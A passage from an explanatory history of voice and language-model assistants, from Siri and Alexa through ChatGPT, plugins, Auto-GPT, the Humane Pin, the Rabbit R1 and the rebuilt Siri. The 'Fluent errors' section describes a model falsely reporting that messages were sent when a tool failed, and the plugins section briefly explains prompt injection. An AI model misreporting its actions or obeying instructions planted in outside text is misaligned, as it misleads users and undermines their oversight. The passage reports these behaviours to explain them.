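Interviews and recordings both show that assistants handled follow-up questions poorly. One of Luger and Sellen's users asked Siri about today's weather and then about tomorrow's, and Siri offered to search the web for "what about tomorrow". Reeves's *Some Conversational Challenges of Talking with Machines* describes a recording in which an Echo gave the forecast for Denver, then gave the forecast for Nottingham when a second person asked "what about next week". Reeves also tried to put a nine-to-five workshop in his calendar. Alexa proposed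 5 p.m., then 4:51 p.m., and cancelled the entry when he said "no" and began to correct it. After a few experiences like this, it made sense for users to keep to one-step commands.

### Health and safety questions

People also brought serious problems to their phones, and misunderstanding these could do more harm than misunderstanding a request for music. In December 2015 and January 2016, Miner, Milstein and colleagues (2016) tested Siri, Google Now, Cortana and Samsung's S Voice with nine statements and questions about mental health, violence and physical health. They used 68 phones and, according to AJMC's *Big gaps in smartphone responses to mental, physical health questions*, repeated each question until they got no new answers.

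UCSF's *Hey Siri, I'm Depressed* (2016) describes how four assistants responded to statements about health and violence. Siri and Google Now answered "I want to commit suicide" with the number of a prevention helpline. Siri also generally recognised physical complaints and pointed to emergency services and nearby hospitals, but the other three recognised none. Only Cortana responded to "I was raped" with a hotline. No assistant recognised "I am being abused" as a cause for concern. Apple added a sexual assault hotline to Siri within days of the study's publication.

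A template can handle a fixed sentence like this one, but not all the ways a frightened person might describe the same situation. The researchers also recorded only the phones' answers and, as Time points out, did not follow what anyone did next.

In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018), Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues gave 54 volunteers written medical problems to solve using Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in turn. One problem was to choose a painkiller for a headache when they also had asthma and a nut allergy and were taking a blood thinner. The volunteers asked questions in their own words, made as many attempts as they liked, and then said what they would do. A physician and a pharmacist rated the worst harm that each action could cause.

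| Result | Number | Share of all tasks | Share of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 394 | 100% | |
| Volunteer settled on an action | 168 | 43% | 100% |
| Action could cause some harm | 49 | 12% | 29% |
| Action could cause death | 27 | 7% | 16% |

The often-quoted 29% and 16% therefore apply only to tasks in which the volunteer reached a decision. They also describe what people said they would do, rather than the share of answers that were wrong. In 13 of the 44 harmful cases that the researchers analysed in detail, the volunteer had asked a complete and correct question and the assistant gave false or partial information. In four others, the assistant failed at first and the volunteer then left out important details on later attempts. Luger and Sellen's users had learned the same habit of shortening requests. Short requests work well for the weather, but a question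 about painkillers needs to mention any blood thinner the person takes.

These figures probably overstate the danger in daily life. The researchers wrote problems in which a wrong choice could do harm, the judges assumed the worst case, and 85% of the volunteers had little or no experience with assistants. The experiment also didn't compare assistants with ordinary web search, so it can't show which was more dangerous. But the volunteers sometimes trusted assistants that misled them. They gave Siri a median trust rating of 6 out of 7, although all seven cases in which an assistant answered a complete question with partial information involved Siri.

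### Who listened to the recordings

In 2017, Cowan's participants suspected that Apple was listening to them and keeping everything. Apple didn't keep everything, but the companies behind voice assistants did pay workers to listen to some recordings, transcribe them and check whether the assistant had responded properly.

In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon used thousands of people around the world to listen to Alexa recordings. In July the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor. In 153 of them nobody had said the wake words, so the devices should not have been recording. Later that month the Guardian reported that Apple's contractors regularly heard medical information, drug deals and couples having sex, a finding quoted in Stephen's *Apple contractors 'regularly hear confidential details' on Siri recordings*.

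Google said its experts reviewed about 0.2% of recordings, and Apple said it reviewed less than 1% of daily requests. The totals were so large that these small shares still meant many recordings, as 0.2% of a billion is two million. Most customers had no reason to expect that a person might listen, because the companies had not made the practice clear.

Apple suspended the reviews in August 2019, apologised, and resumed them only for customers who agreed, using its own employees. Google stopped reviewing recordings in the European Union after Hamburg's data protection authority opened proceedings, and it later asked users for permission again. Amazon let customers opt out. The default mattered because few people changed their settings. In Ammari's survey, about 70% of owners knew about the command history, but only about 11% had ever looked at it or deleted anything from it. *Alexa, Are You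 Listening?* (2018) found that smart speaker users traded privacy for convenience and rarely used the privacy controls.

In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million penalty after the US Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department accused it of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to honour parents' requests to delete them. The case did not concern who heard the recordings. The order also required Amazon to delete inactive child accounts.

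The lawsuits against Apple and Google were closer to the 2019 disclosures. Customers claimed that the assistants had recorded private conversations without a wake word, and that other people or companies had received the recordings. Apple agreed to a $95 million settlement, made public in January 2025, which offered up to $20 per device. In January 2026, Google agreed to pay $68 million. Both companies denied wrongdoing, and Apple said it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles. Because both companies settled, no court decided how often the assistants had recorded people by accident or whether anyone had used the recordings for advertising, as some plaintiffs suspected.

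### The debate over female voices

In May 2019 UNESCO published *I'd Blush If I Could*, a report named after a reply Siri once gave to a sexist insult. UNESCO criticized companies for giving their assistants female voices by default, and often female names, and then having them respond meekly or flirtatiously to abuse. It argued that people learn to associate women with certain roles through repeated exposure, and that millions of obedient female assistants would strengthen the link between women and service. It recommended that companies stop making assistants female by default and program them to discourage insults.

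The companies usually defended their choice by saying that customers preferred a woman's voice. Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher who studied how people respond to talking machines, had said in 2011 that it was much easier to find a female voice that everyone liked than a male one. This explains the commercial choice but does not answer UNESCO's objection, because customers' preferences may come from the same stereotype. But UNESCO relied mainly on general research about bias and had no experiment showing that living with Alexa changed how anyone treated women.

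The interviews suggest that an assistant's voice affects how people think of it. Siri's default voice in Britain was male, and one of Luger and Sellen's mostly British interviewees compared it to "a bad boyfriend". One of Cowan's participants switched Siri to Japanese and found it more serious and polite. But other things mattered too, since none of the Google Now users called it "he" or "she", even though it could also speak. A human name and scripted jokes may matter as much as the voice.

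By September 2019 Google was labelling its assistant's voices with colours and assigning new American users one of two at random. From 2021 Apple asked people setting up Siri in English to choose a voice, with none preselected. Amazon added a male-sounding voice for Alexa that year but kept the original as the default. Google's and Apple's changes probably affected more people than Amazon's, because customers had to seek out Alexa's second voice. Apple had also already replaced Siri's reply "I'd blush if I could", which UNESCO's report used as its title, with "I don't know how to respond to that".

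### When a narrow assistant was enough

Most of the people in the largest set of logs were content with their voice assistant, although they used it mainly for lights and audio and companies had advertised much more. Of the 173 users in the study by Trippas and colleagues, 85% were at least slightly satisfied with Google Assistant, and 68% were moderately or extremely satisfied. The figures leave out people who had stopped using the product, but they show that a user could be happy with an assistant that did only a few things.

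The tasks people chose each took one short command, the user could tell at once whether it had worked, and a mistake wasted only a few seconds. By Horvitz's rule, an assistant can be wrong fairly often on such tasks and still be worth using. In Ammari's Alexa logs, about 11% of entries were requests the device did not understand or conversation it mistook for a command, or roughly two entries on a typical day of use. That error rate is irritating when setting a kitchen timer, but it would be intolerable in an assistant that sent emails to a customer's boss.

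Speech also had an advantage when people's hands were wet, dirty or full. In a few of the long sessions that Trippas and colleagues examined, people asked questions while working on something and used the answers as they went. To get the same information from a phone, they would have had to stop and pick it up.

For some disabled people the advantage was much larger. One of Luger and Sellen's interviewees, a telecare adviser, had bought an iPhone to find uses for Siri among his clients, who had physical and mental health problems. He was more forgiving of its mistakes than most of the other interviewees because he could see what a working assistant would do for his clients. Alisha Pradhan and colleagues analysed 346 Amazon reviews of the Echo that mentioned disabled users for their 2018 paper, *Accessibility Came by Accident*. They found that people used the Echo in ways its makers had probably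 not planned, including to practise for speech therapy and to help carers.

Being able to turn on a lamp by voice matters far more to someone who can't reach the switch than to someone who can, because it may save them from having to call for help. Small smart speakers also cost far less than DragonDictate had, often under $50.

The benefits were uneven, however. Garg and Sengupta cite findings that people with visual impairments had trouble discovering what a smart speaker could do, and that people with memory loss had trouble remembering the commands. A speaker that communicates only by voice is also of little use to someone who is deaf, or whose speech the recogniser can't follow. An unfamiliar accent could also shut out people without a disability. Bickmore and colleagues accepted only native English speakers into their experiment because the three assistants had misrecognised non-native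 speakers so often in a pilot test.

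## 2022 to 2024: ChatGPT and the first assistants built on language models

On 30 November 2022 the artificial intelligence company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that replied to typed questions and instructions on almost any subject. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it in a thread that the programmer Simon Willison later reprinted on his blog. Altman predicted that people would talk to a computer and "get what you want, for increasingly complex definitions of 'want'", but he called ChatGPT an early demo with a lot of limitations.

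OpenAI seems to have had low expectations for ChatGPT. Willison cites a Forbes report that the company nearly didn't release it. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, more than a million people tried it within days, which apparently surprised the team that built it. The same article argued that ChatGPT was not much more capable than earlier versions of the model behind it and made the same kinds of mistakes. The article was right about the mistakes, but most people had never used the earlier versions, and a free chat window let them make requests in their own words.

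OpenAI (2022) called the release of ChatGPT a "research preview" and said it wanted users' feedback. Unlike an Echo, which could turn on a lamp, ChatGPT had no access to users' devices. It also had no access to the web or to anyone's calendar or email, so it was not yet a personal assistant agent.

### From predicting text to following requests

Like IBM's trigram model, a large language model estimates what word is likely to come next. It takes in thousands of previous words rather than two, and replaces the trigram model's table of counts with a neural network trained on more than 1.4 trillion words, according to Li and colleagues. It can therefore learn patterns that no table of three-word sequences could hold. "Push dinner back a day" and "can we eat tomorrow instead?" have no words in common, but similar replies tend to follow them, so the model learns to treat them alike.

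A model with only this training continues whatever text it is given, which often doesn't help the user. Given a question, it might produce four more questions, as if completing an exam paper. OpenAI added two further kinds of training. First, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate the assistant's side. Second, trainers ranked several replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies as the trainers would, and adjusted the original model until its replies scored well.

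ChatGPT's trainers supplied examples of helpful replies, and the model could extend these to requests that nobody had foreseen, so it did not need a list of permitted requests. It also picked up the trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more thorough, and OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT was often too wordy.

### Moving a dinner

If a user said "move Friday's dinner to Saturday and tell the guests", an assistant of Alexa's generation would compare the sentence with its templates. One might cover moving an event, with slots for the event and the new day, and another might cover sending a message, with slots for the recipient and the text. With no template for the whole request, the assistant might move the dinner and ignore the rest, or say that it didn't understand. It would also struggle to fill the recipient slot, because "the guests" is not a name in the user's contacts. A developer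 could write a template for the whole request, but it wouldn't cover variations such as telling everyone except the user's boss.

A language model can interpret the request, but it needs another program to act on it. As OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains, a model by itself can only produce text. The surrounding program therefore adds a description of each available tool to the model's input, including what the tool does and which details it needs. When the model writes a tool call, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the input, and the model uses that result to choose the next step. The loop ends when the model writes a reply to the user instead of another call. An invented run might go like this:

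| Step | Model's output | Result from the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find "dinner" in Friday's calendar | Dinner at home, 7 p.m., with Ana, Ben and Chloe |
| 2 | Check Saturday evening | Free |
| 3 | Move the dinner to Saturday at 7 p.m. | Moved |
| 4 | Text the three guests about the new day | Sent to Ana and Ben; no phone number for Chloe |
| 5 | Look up Chloe's email address | Found |
| 6 | Email Chloe about the new day | Sent |
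| 7 | Tell the user what has changed | |

The model chose steps 5 and 6 because of the result at step 4. No developer had planned them, whereas a template would have needed a rule for guests without phone numbers. Li and colleagues sort assistants into five levels of intelligence and place most template-based products on the first level, where a developer or user specifies every step. The dinner request belongs on the third, where the assistant makes a plan and revises it as results come in.

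Developers could teach a model to use tools by training it on particular ones, which was expensive and tied it to those tools, or by describing the tools in its input, which tended to fail when there were a great many. Templates still had one advantage. A programmer had fixed their steps, so they ran the same way every time, which matters more than the ability to plan when the task is setting a kitchen timer.

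### Fluent errors

A template system that can't handle a request usually stops and reports that it can't. A language model can always produce another likely word, so it may give a wrong answer in the same confident tone as a right one, or report an action it hasn't taken. Suppose the messaging tool fails at step 4 and none of the texts go out. The model may well still write something like "Done, I've let everyone know", because such a reply often follows similar requests in its training text. It may even write this without having called the tool. The user then learns that the texts weren't sent only when three guests arrive on Friday evening.

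Donald Norman's gulf of evaluation is therefore wider than it was with Siri. An apology from Siri at least showed users that something had gone wrong, while a false confirmation discourages them from checking. One safeguard is to have the program show the messages it actually sent, rather than rely on the model's account of them. But a program can't always determine whether a whole task is complete, which Li and colleagues list as an unsolved problem in 2024.

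OpenAI acknowledged at launch that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. Training on rankings had no independent source of truth. A model trained to be more cautious would decline questions it could answer correctly. Finally, the best reply depends on what the model has learned rather than what the trainer knows. For example, if a trainer's reply includes a battle date the model has never learned, the model may start to state dates confidently whether or not it has learned them.

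ChatGPT also usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant instead of asking. This did little harm in conversation, because the user could rephrase. Guessing became riskier once models could send messages and spend money. Under Eric Horvitz's rule, an assistant should ask more often as mistakes become more serious.

### Plugins

In March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins, its first attempt to let ChatGPT take actions. Plugins connected ChatGPT to other companies' services, including Expedia and Kayak for travel, OpenTable for restaurants, Instacart for groceries and Slack for messages. OpenAI said possible uses ranged from browsing product catalogues to booking flights and ordering food.

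At first, OpenAI offered plugins only to people on a waiting list, giving priority to a small number of developers and paying subscribers. It opened them to all subscribers that May. OpenAI's own browser plugin could read web pages but not fill in forms, so it could not make a booking on a website. OpenAI had reason to be careful, because its testers had found that, without safeguards, plugins could send fraudulent email or be exploited through prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in outside text.

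The plugins were not popular. According to Rickard's *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, Altman said at an event that plugins other than the browser lacked product-market fit, meaning roughly that too few people wanted them. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI later asked for the published account of his remarks to be taken down. Rickard suggested in June 2023 that the model chose the wrong plugins or failed to link several calls reliably. If each call worked 95% of the time, a request that needed five calls would succeed only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

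Rickard also thought chat was the wrong place for plugins, because people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website. Willison agreed. He used OpenAI's browser and its code-running plugin every day but had found no third-party plugin worth keeping. OpenAI repeated a mistake Amazon had made with Alexa skills by making users choose which plugins to enable before they started a conversation.

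OpenAI took plugins off ChatGPT's home screen in November 2023. Gizmodo reports that developers had built thousands since March. *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, says that users could no longer start conversations with plugins from 19 March 2024 and could continue existing ones only until 9 April. OpenAI replaced plugins with GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that people could make without writing code. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPTs could do everything plugins had done.

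### Auto-GPT

A week after the plugin announcement, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free program that ran the tool-call loop with much less supervision. The user typed a few goals, such as researching a market and writing a report on it. At each step, the program prompted GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to write its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command, such as a web search. The program ran the command, added the result to the model's input and started again. By default, the user had to approve every command, but a "continuous" setting removed that check.

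Richards presented the program as an experiment in making GPT-4 fully autonomous. Enthusiasts on social media promised far more, including businesses that would run themselves. Users often found that it repeated the same search or lost track of what it had already done. An early mistake stayed in the model's input and could cause errors in every later step.

Failed attempts were also expensive. At 2023 prices, filling GPT-4's standard input of about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost 24 cents, so an attempt that took 50 steps and filled the input each time cost $12, even if it produced nothing useful.

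An early test result is consistent with these complaints. In 2023, the best agent using GPT-4 completed about 14% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, which tests agents on working copies of websites, compared with 78% for people. This low score helps explain why so few people kept using Auto-GPT, even though later assistants still used its loop. Agents released from 2025 onwards have completed well over half of the tasks.

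### The voice demonstration of May 2024

ChatGPT had been able to talk since September 2023, using a chain of separate models much like Alexa's. When GPT-4 generated the replies, users waited an average of 5.4 seconds. GPT-4 received only text, so it could not detect whether the speaker was laughing.

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a single model that took in sound and produced sound. It gave an average response time of 0.32 seconds, about as quick as a person in conversation. On stage, staff interrupted the model in mid-sentence, asked it to tell a story more dramatically, and had it interpret between English and Italian. Users got these abilities in stages:

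| Date in 2024 | What users received |
|---|---|
| 13 May | GPT-4o for text and images, with the new voice promised to subscribers within weeks |
| June | A postponement of about a month |
| 30 July | The new voice, for a small group of subscribers |
| 24 September | The new voice, for subscribers in most countries |
| December | Live video, which had also been part of the May demonstration |

The staged release confused people because users could select "4o" in the app straight away. Two days after the event, Willison published a post explaining that this mode did not yet have the new features. Most subscribers waited more than four months for a conversation like the one demonstrated on stage.

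When the voice was finally released, it responded quickly and could handle interruptions, much as it had in the demonstration. It still couldn't reschedule a user's dinner, because it had no access to their calendar or messages.

### The Humane AI Pin

Two start-ups tried to sell language models in their own devices. Humane, founded by former Apple employees Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno, announced its AI Pin in November 2023. The pin fastened to the user's clothes, listened when they touched it and projected text onto their palm. It cost $699 plus $24 a month. Humane said the pin could make calls, send texts, play music, take photos and identify what was in front of it, without apps. The company pitched it as a possible replacement for the smartphone and raised $230 million from investors including Altman (Nolan, 2025, *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*).

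Information Age reports that in the launch video for Humane's AI Pin, Chaudhri asked when the next eclipse was and where to see it. The pin gave the right date, 8 April 2024, but recommended Exmouth in Australia and East Timor, although the eclipse was going to cross Mexico and the United States. The Independent suggests that the model had probably learned from news coverage of the April 2023 eclipse, which Exmouth had been one of the best places to see. Humane, which had published the video without catching the mistake, attributed it to a bug in pre-release software, according to Shacknews' *Humane says two pre-recorded AI Pin demos had incorrect results*.

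The pins shipped in April 2024, and Gizmodo's *Early Reviewers of Humane AI Pin Aren’t Impressed* collects the first reactions:

- David Pierce of The Verge waited up to ten seconds for a weather forecast. When he asked for a Beyoncé song, the pin read out its internal instructions for handling music requests.
- Julian Chokkattu of Wired learned from it, wrongly, that California had banned high-fructose corn syrup.
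- The YouTube reviewer Marques Brownlee called it one of the worst new products he had ever reviewed. It told him there was no information about a basketball team's next game, which he quickly found on his phone.
- Several reviewers complained of heat and poor battery life, but some were impressed by its translations.

The pin also launched without timers, email or calendar access, though Humane promised to add timers and calendar access that summer. Leaving out timers was strange, given how much people use them on smart speakers. Inverse found that the pin failed questions it had previously answered correctly, although resetting the device fixed many of the reviewer's problems. Willison (2024) quotes The Verge's complaint that a phone constantly shows people their options and the results of their choices, while using the pin felt "like wishing on a star".

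Humane had hoped to sell 100,000 pins in the first year. According to leaked documents from August 2024, reported in Engadget's *People are returning Humane AI Pins faster than the company can sell*, it had sold about 10,000, and customers still had about 7,000 of them. Silicon Republic's *The Humane AI Pin is facing a wave of product returns* (2024) puts sales at more than $9 million and returns at more than $1 million. The other 3,000 pins would have cost about $2.1 million, so customers may have cancelled some of those orders before delivery.

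In February 2025 HP agreed to pay $116 million for Humane's software, patents and most of its staff, but not the pin. The price was about half of what investors had put in. Nolan reports that the pins would stop connecting to Humane's servers on 28 February, ten days after the announcement, and that only customers still within the 90-day return period could get a refund. Anyone who bought a pin in April 2024 therefore had less than a year's use of it.

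### The Rabbit R1

Rabbit made a bolder promise for its R1, at a much lower price. Jesse Lyu introduced the orange device, half the size of an iPhone, in January 2024 for $199 with no subscription. The user held down a button and spoke. According to Michigan Public (2024), Rabbit said the device would order food through DoorDash, call an Uber and book a family's holiday. It was supposed to do this with a "large action model", which learned how people used websites and apps and then imitated them. Each company would then not have needed to build a connection, a requirement that had been the main limit on both Siri and the plugins.

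When the R1 shipped in April, it connected to only four services and offered no way to book a holiday. TechSpot's *Hyped Rabbit R1 AI device faces harsh criticism in first reviews* notes that it didn't always work with those four. TechRadar's *Rabbit R1 AI companion* reports that the reviewer could not sign in to DoorDash and that Spotify music requests required a paid account. The image generator Midjourney worked, but the pictures appeared in another company's app.

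A Digital Trends reviewer in Portage, Michigan, recorded some of the R1's typical mistakes. It repeatedly gave the weather for other places, including Houston, and suggested a coffee shop in Illinois. Asked for the date of the 2024 American football draft, it gave the dates for 2022 and, a second later, those for 2023. Asked what to see and eat on a trip to Paris, it opened DoorDash. It seems to have connected the word "eat" with ordering food, much as Siri had once mistaken a question about guitar chords for a music request.

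In City AM's *Rabbit R1 founder defends ‘unfinished’ AI gadget*, Lyu objects to comparing a new device with 20-year-old technology, and points out that the first iPhone had no app store. However, the first iPhone could make phone calls on the day it went on sale. Lyu's argument is a reasonable defence of a device with few features, but it doesn't excuse advertising features that the device lacked.

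More than 100,000 people bought the R1, far more than bought the pin, but few kept using it. According to 9to5Google, Lyu estimated that people used only about 5,000 of the devices daily. Other accounts of the same interview give 5,000 as the number in use at any given moment, which would mean many more over a whole day. In November 2024 Rabbit added a "teach mode", which let users show the device how to carry out a task on a website. Fortune (2024) reports that twenty testers had prepared more than 400 lessons for it, and quotes Lyu as saying that teenagers were the main users.

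Rabbit, unlike Humane, survived, and in September 2026 it announced the general release of OS3, which it calls an agentic operating system (rabbit, 2026). According to TechSpot's *Rabbit launches OS3, an agentic AI platform for desktop, Telegram, and iMessage* (2026), OS3 works through a program on the user's own Windows, Mac or Linux computer and can use the files and software already there. The R1 was still on sale for $199 that month, advertised for conversation, translation and voice recording, according to *rabbit r1* (Downes, 2026).

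Neither device started with access to the calendars, messages and accounts on people's phones. A phone maker could give its own assistant that access, but Humane and Rabbit had to build it one service at a time while charging customers for a second device.

### What 25 experts expected

For their 2024 survey of the field, Li and colleagues interviewed 25 senior engineers, researchers and managers from eight companies that made phone assistants, smart-home products and car systems. The conversations were informal and not everyone answered every question, so a percentage may represent only a dozen people. The answers can still be compared with what has happened since:

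| Question | Answer in 2024 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where should the model run? | 88% preferred to divide the work between the device and remote servers | Partly met: Apple Intelligence works this way, but ChatGPT became hugely popular while running on servers |
| How should people use it? | 61% ranked voice first and 23% a text box | Partly met: voice works far better, but most people type to chatbots |
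| What should it take in besides text? | Images came second to text, ahead of voice | Met: leading models accept images as a matter of course |
| What most needs developing? | 48% ranked more intelligent, autonomous decisions first | Largely met: agents can now operate a browser through many steps |
| Which of four model abilities matters least? | 61% chose the ability to handle long inputs | Wrong for assistants that carry out long tasks |

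The last answer was reasonable for the products these experts were building, since a car assistant that responds to "turn up the heating" doesn't need to remember much. But in the tool-call loop, every result goes back into the model's input, so a model with a short input limit will lose the beginning of a long task, as Auto-GPT often did.

The experts objected to relying on servers because responses were slow, costs were high and personal data had to be sent to a company. About 82% of those who answered were dissatisfied with that arrangement. Many worked for companies that sell devices, so they had a commercial reason to want the model on the device. They were right about the privacy problem but overestimated how much it would put people off, as owners of smart speakers had already shown.

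They also described an ideal assistant. Some of what they wanted, such as help with drafting documents, soon became ordinary, and many people now turn to chatbots for emotional support. Their most ambitious hope was for a digital representative that could attend meetings and go to work in the user's place. Software that joins a meeting to take notes is now common, but Li and colleagues' highest level requires an assistant that safely and reliably expresses opinions on the user's behalf. A promise made to a client in the user's name may be harder to correct than a mistake in the notes.

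## 2023 to 2026: rebuilding Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant

At the start of 2023, Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant could set timers on hundreds of millions of devices but failed at most requests their developers had not foreseen. ChatGPT could interpret almost any request but could not control household devices such as lamps. Apple, Amazon and Google soon promised assistants that could do both. Amazon demonstrated an Alexa with a large language model in September 2023, Google announced a similar Assistant two weeks later, and Apple showed a more personal Siri in June 2024. Apple and Amazon each took more than two years to go from demonstration to general release, and Google missed its deadline for retiring the old Assistant.

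### Why a language model was hard to add

In January 2025 Rohit Prasad, who ran Amazon's artificial general intelligence research and had previously led Alexa's scientists, told the Financial Times that invented answers had to be "close to zero" before the new Alexa could launch. He also said people underestimated how many services Alexa worked with. Those services received billions of requests a week, and Amazon had to carry them out reliably, quickly and cheaply.

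Matching a request to a template takes almost no computation, while a large model does billions of calculations for every word it reads or writes. If a model added a hypothetical tenth of a cent to the cost of each request, a billion requests a week would cost an extra $52 million a year. Many requests need several rounds of the tool-call loop, which multiplies the cost. Amazon was already losing money on customers who mostly asked for timers and the weather.

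Each round also takes time. Reuters reported in August 2024 that early versions of the new Alexa, running on Amazon's own models, sometimes took six or seven seconds to acknowledge a request and reply. Amazon turned to Anthropic's Claude model for much of the work. Most people will wait seven seconds for a holiday plan, but with that delay, turning on a light by voice can take longer than walking to the switch.

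Reliability was a harder problem. The old assistants filled in templates, but a language model writes each tool call afresh, so the same request can produce slightly different calls on different days. Varied wording does no harm in conversation, but the program that controls the lamps may reject a call with one wrong room name. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told The Verge in December 2025 that the old assistants only had to spot key words and fill in a few blanks, while a language model has to compose the whole call in exactly the right form. If a model got 99% of household commands right, the Alexa users in Ammari's logs, who gave about 18 commands on a typical day, would run into one of these failures about every six days, in addition to misheard words. At 99.9%, they would run into one about every eight weeks.

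The old integrations made these problems worse. A model needs a description of a tool to use it, and Alexa worked with tens of thousands of services and devices. If each description took 200 tokens, 10,000 of them would take up two million tokens of input before the user had said anything. Another component therefore has to pick a few likely tools first, and it can pick the wrong ones. To handle this, Amazon grouped tools and instructions into what it called "experts", each for one kind of job such as music or household devices, and passed each request to the right group.

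Another approach, which Apple tried, was to keep the old system for simple commands and send everything else to the model. But some requests need both. The old system can handle "set a timer for fifteen minutes", but "set a timer for as long as this pasta needs" requires a model to work out the time and the old system to start the timer. If the user then says "add two minutes", both systems have to identify the same timer. According to Bloomberg, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told employees in August 2025 that merging the two systems had not produced good enough results, and that Apple had replaced the whole design.

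### The Siri that Apple advertised

Apple presented the new Siri on 10 June 2024 as part of Apple Intelligence, a set of features based on language and image models. In the demonstration, an Apple manager asked when her mother's flight would land, and Siri found the flight in an email and looked up its progress. Then she asked about their lunch plans, which Siri found in a text message, and how long it would take to get to lunch from the airport. Apple promised that Siri would draw on the user's personal information, understand what was on the screen, and take actions within and across apps.

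Apple advertised these abilities when it launched the iPhone 16 that September. In one commercial, the actor Bella Ramsey saw a familiar face at a party and asked Siri for the name of a man from a meeting at a café a couple of months earlier. Siri answered at once. Apple had not yet released this feature to customers.

On 7 March 2025 Apple announced that it was delaying Siri's personal features. In a statement reprinted in TidBITS's *Apple Delays “More Personalized” Siri* (2025), the company listed smaller improvements it had made, such as typing to Siri and a connection to ChatGPT, and admitted that the personal features would "take us longer than we thought". It now expected to release them in the coming year. Apple withdrew the commercial, and within two weeks it had moved responsibility for Siri from John Giannandrea, its head of artificial intelligence, to Mike Rockwell, who had led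 the development of the Vision Pro headset.

Bloomberg obtained an account of a staff meeting that month at which a senior Siri manager, Robby Walker, called the delay embarrassing and said that the features worked only between two thirds and 80% of the time. The plaintiffs in Fazio v. Apple had never managed to supply such a task success rate for the original Siri. The blogger John Gruber argued that Apple's 2024 demonstration was a concept video, much like *Knowledge Navigator*, passed off as a product. Federighi told the Wall Street Journal in June 2025 that it had shown real, working software. Both could be nearly right. Three requests in a row would all succeed about half the time at an 80% success rate, and about 30% of the time at two thirds, so a film crew would need only a few takes, whereas a customer asking about a parent's flight would need the features to work the first time.

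Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple for false advertising on 19 March 2025, and other buyers brought similar claims. Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million to settle, according to a MacRumors report quoted in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026). The plaintiffs had a much simpler argument than Fazio. Nobody could use the advertised Siri features at all, so they didn't need to show how often those features should work.

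The settlement covers Americans who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025 (Levine 2026, *Apple Intelligence Settlement*). Claims opened on 21 September 2026 (Viviani 2026, *iPhone owners included in Apple’s $250 million settlement can begin filing claims*), and buyers have until 21 December to file. Buyers receive $25 per device, which can rise to $95. One developer quoted by Tsai guessed that lawyers would take a quarter of the $250 million, as is common. That would leave enough for 7.5 million devices at $25 each, or about 2 million at $95.

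Tsai thought $25 was poor consolation for someone who had spent $800 or more on a phone for features that never arrived. But every phone in the settlement can run the Siri that Apple eventually released, so owners who kept their phones got the feature about two years after paying for it.

### Help from Google

Apple's own models were not good enough for the new design. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's models on Google's Gemini. Bloomberg had earlier put the price at about $1 billion a year. The models would run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system. Apple says the system deletes personal data after answering a request and that nobody, including Apple, sees it.

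The agreement didn't bring the features immediately. Apple had planned to release them that spring, but in February Bloomberg reported that testers had found Siri too slow and prone to mishandling requests, and that some features would be delayed again.

On 8 June 2026 Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, "a profoundly more capable and personal assistant" that it said it had rebuilt from the ground up. Apple said a component called the system orchestrator connects the models to an index of the user's information and a set of app actions, both stored on the device. The announcement included no success rate. When Apple released Siri AI with iOS 27 on 14 September, it still labelled the assistant a beta, as it had the first Siri in 2011.

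### What reviewers found

Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* repeats a 2018 experiment on the June test version of the new Siri. One request was for a romantic Italian restaurant near the user's office, the kind of request the original Siri company had built its domain models to handle. The previous Siri had always had trouble with "near my office", but the new one handled it flawlessly.

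The new Siri also follows a conversation. In Techlicious' *Is the New Siri Really Better*, a reviewer asked it to turn on a 7:30 alarm, then asked what other alarms there were around that time. Siri listed 7:33 and 7:36, and turned on both when the reviewer told it to turn "those" on as well. In 2015, a user in Luger and Sellen's study could not get Siri to move from today's weather to tomorrow's.

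Two people who used Siri AI for months give the fullest accounts of the released version. *iOS 27 Review* (Moren, 2026) is based on a summer of testing and was published on release day. *Siri Successes and Failures* (podfeet, 2026) draws on a podcaster's notes from October about what Siri AI got right and wrong. The table compares their experiences, and those of the reviewer Federico Viticci, with the promises of June 2024.

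| Promised in 2024 | What worked in autumn 2026 | What didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Find things in the user's messages, mail and photos | Moren got the date of a pool party and the guests' names from his wife's texts; podfeet found a donation from 2025 and the collection time of an order | Moren warns of misunderstandings and invented answers, as with other language models |
| Understand what is on the screen | Moren had it add a flight from a web page to his calendar | It can misread what the user wants to know |
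| Take actions within apps | It played an old podcast episode that Moren identified only by its subject; it usually set podfeet's reminders and sent Telegram messages | It sometimes demanded that podfeet unlock the phone, or said it could not send a Telegram |
| Take actions across apps | Viticci found it well integrated with Apple's apps and compatible apps from other companies | He missed the longer, more independent work that rival assistants can do |

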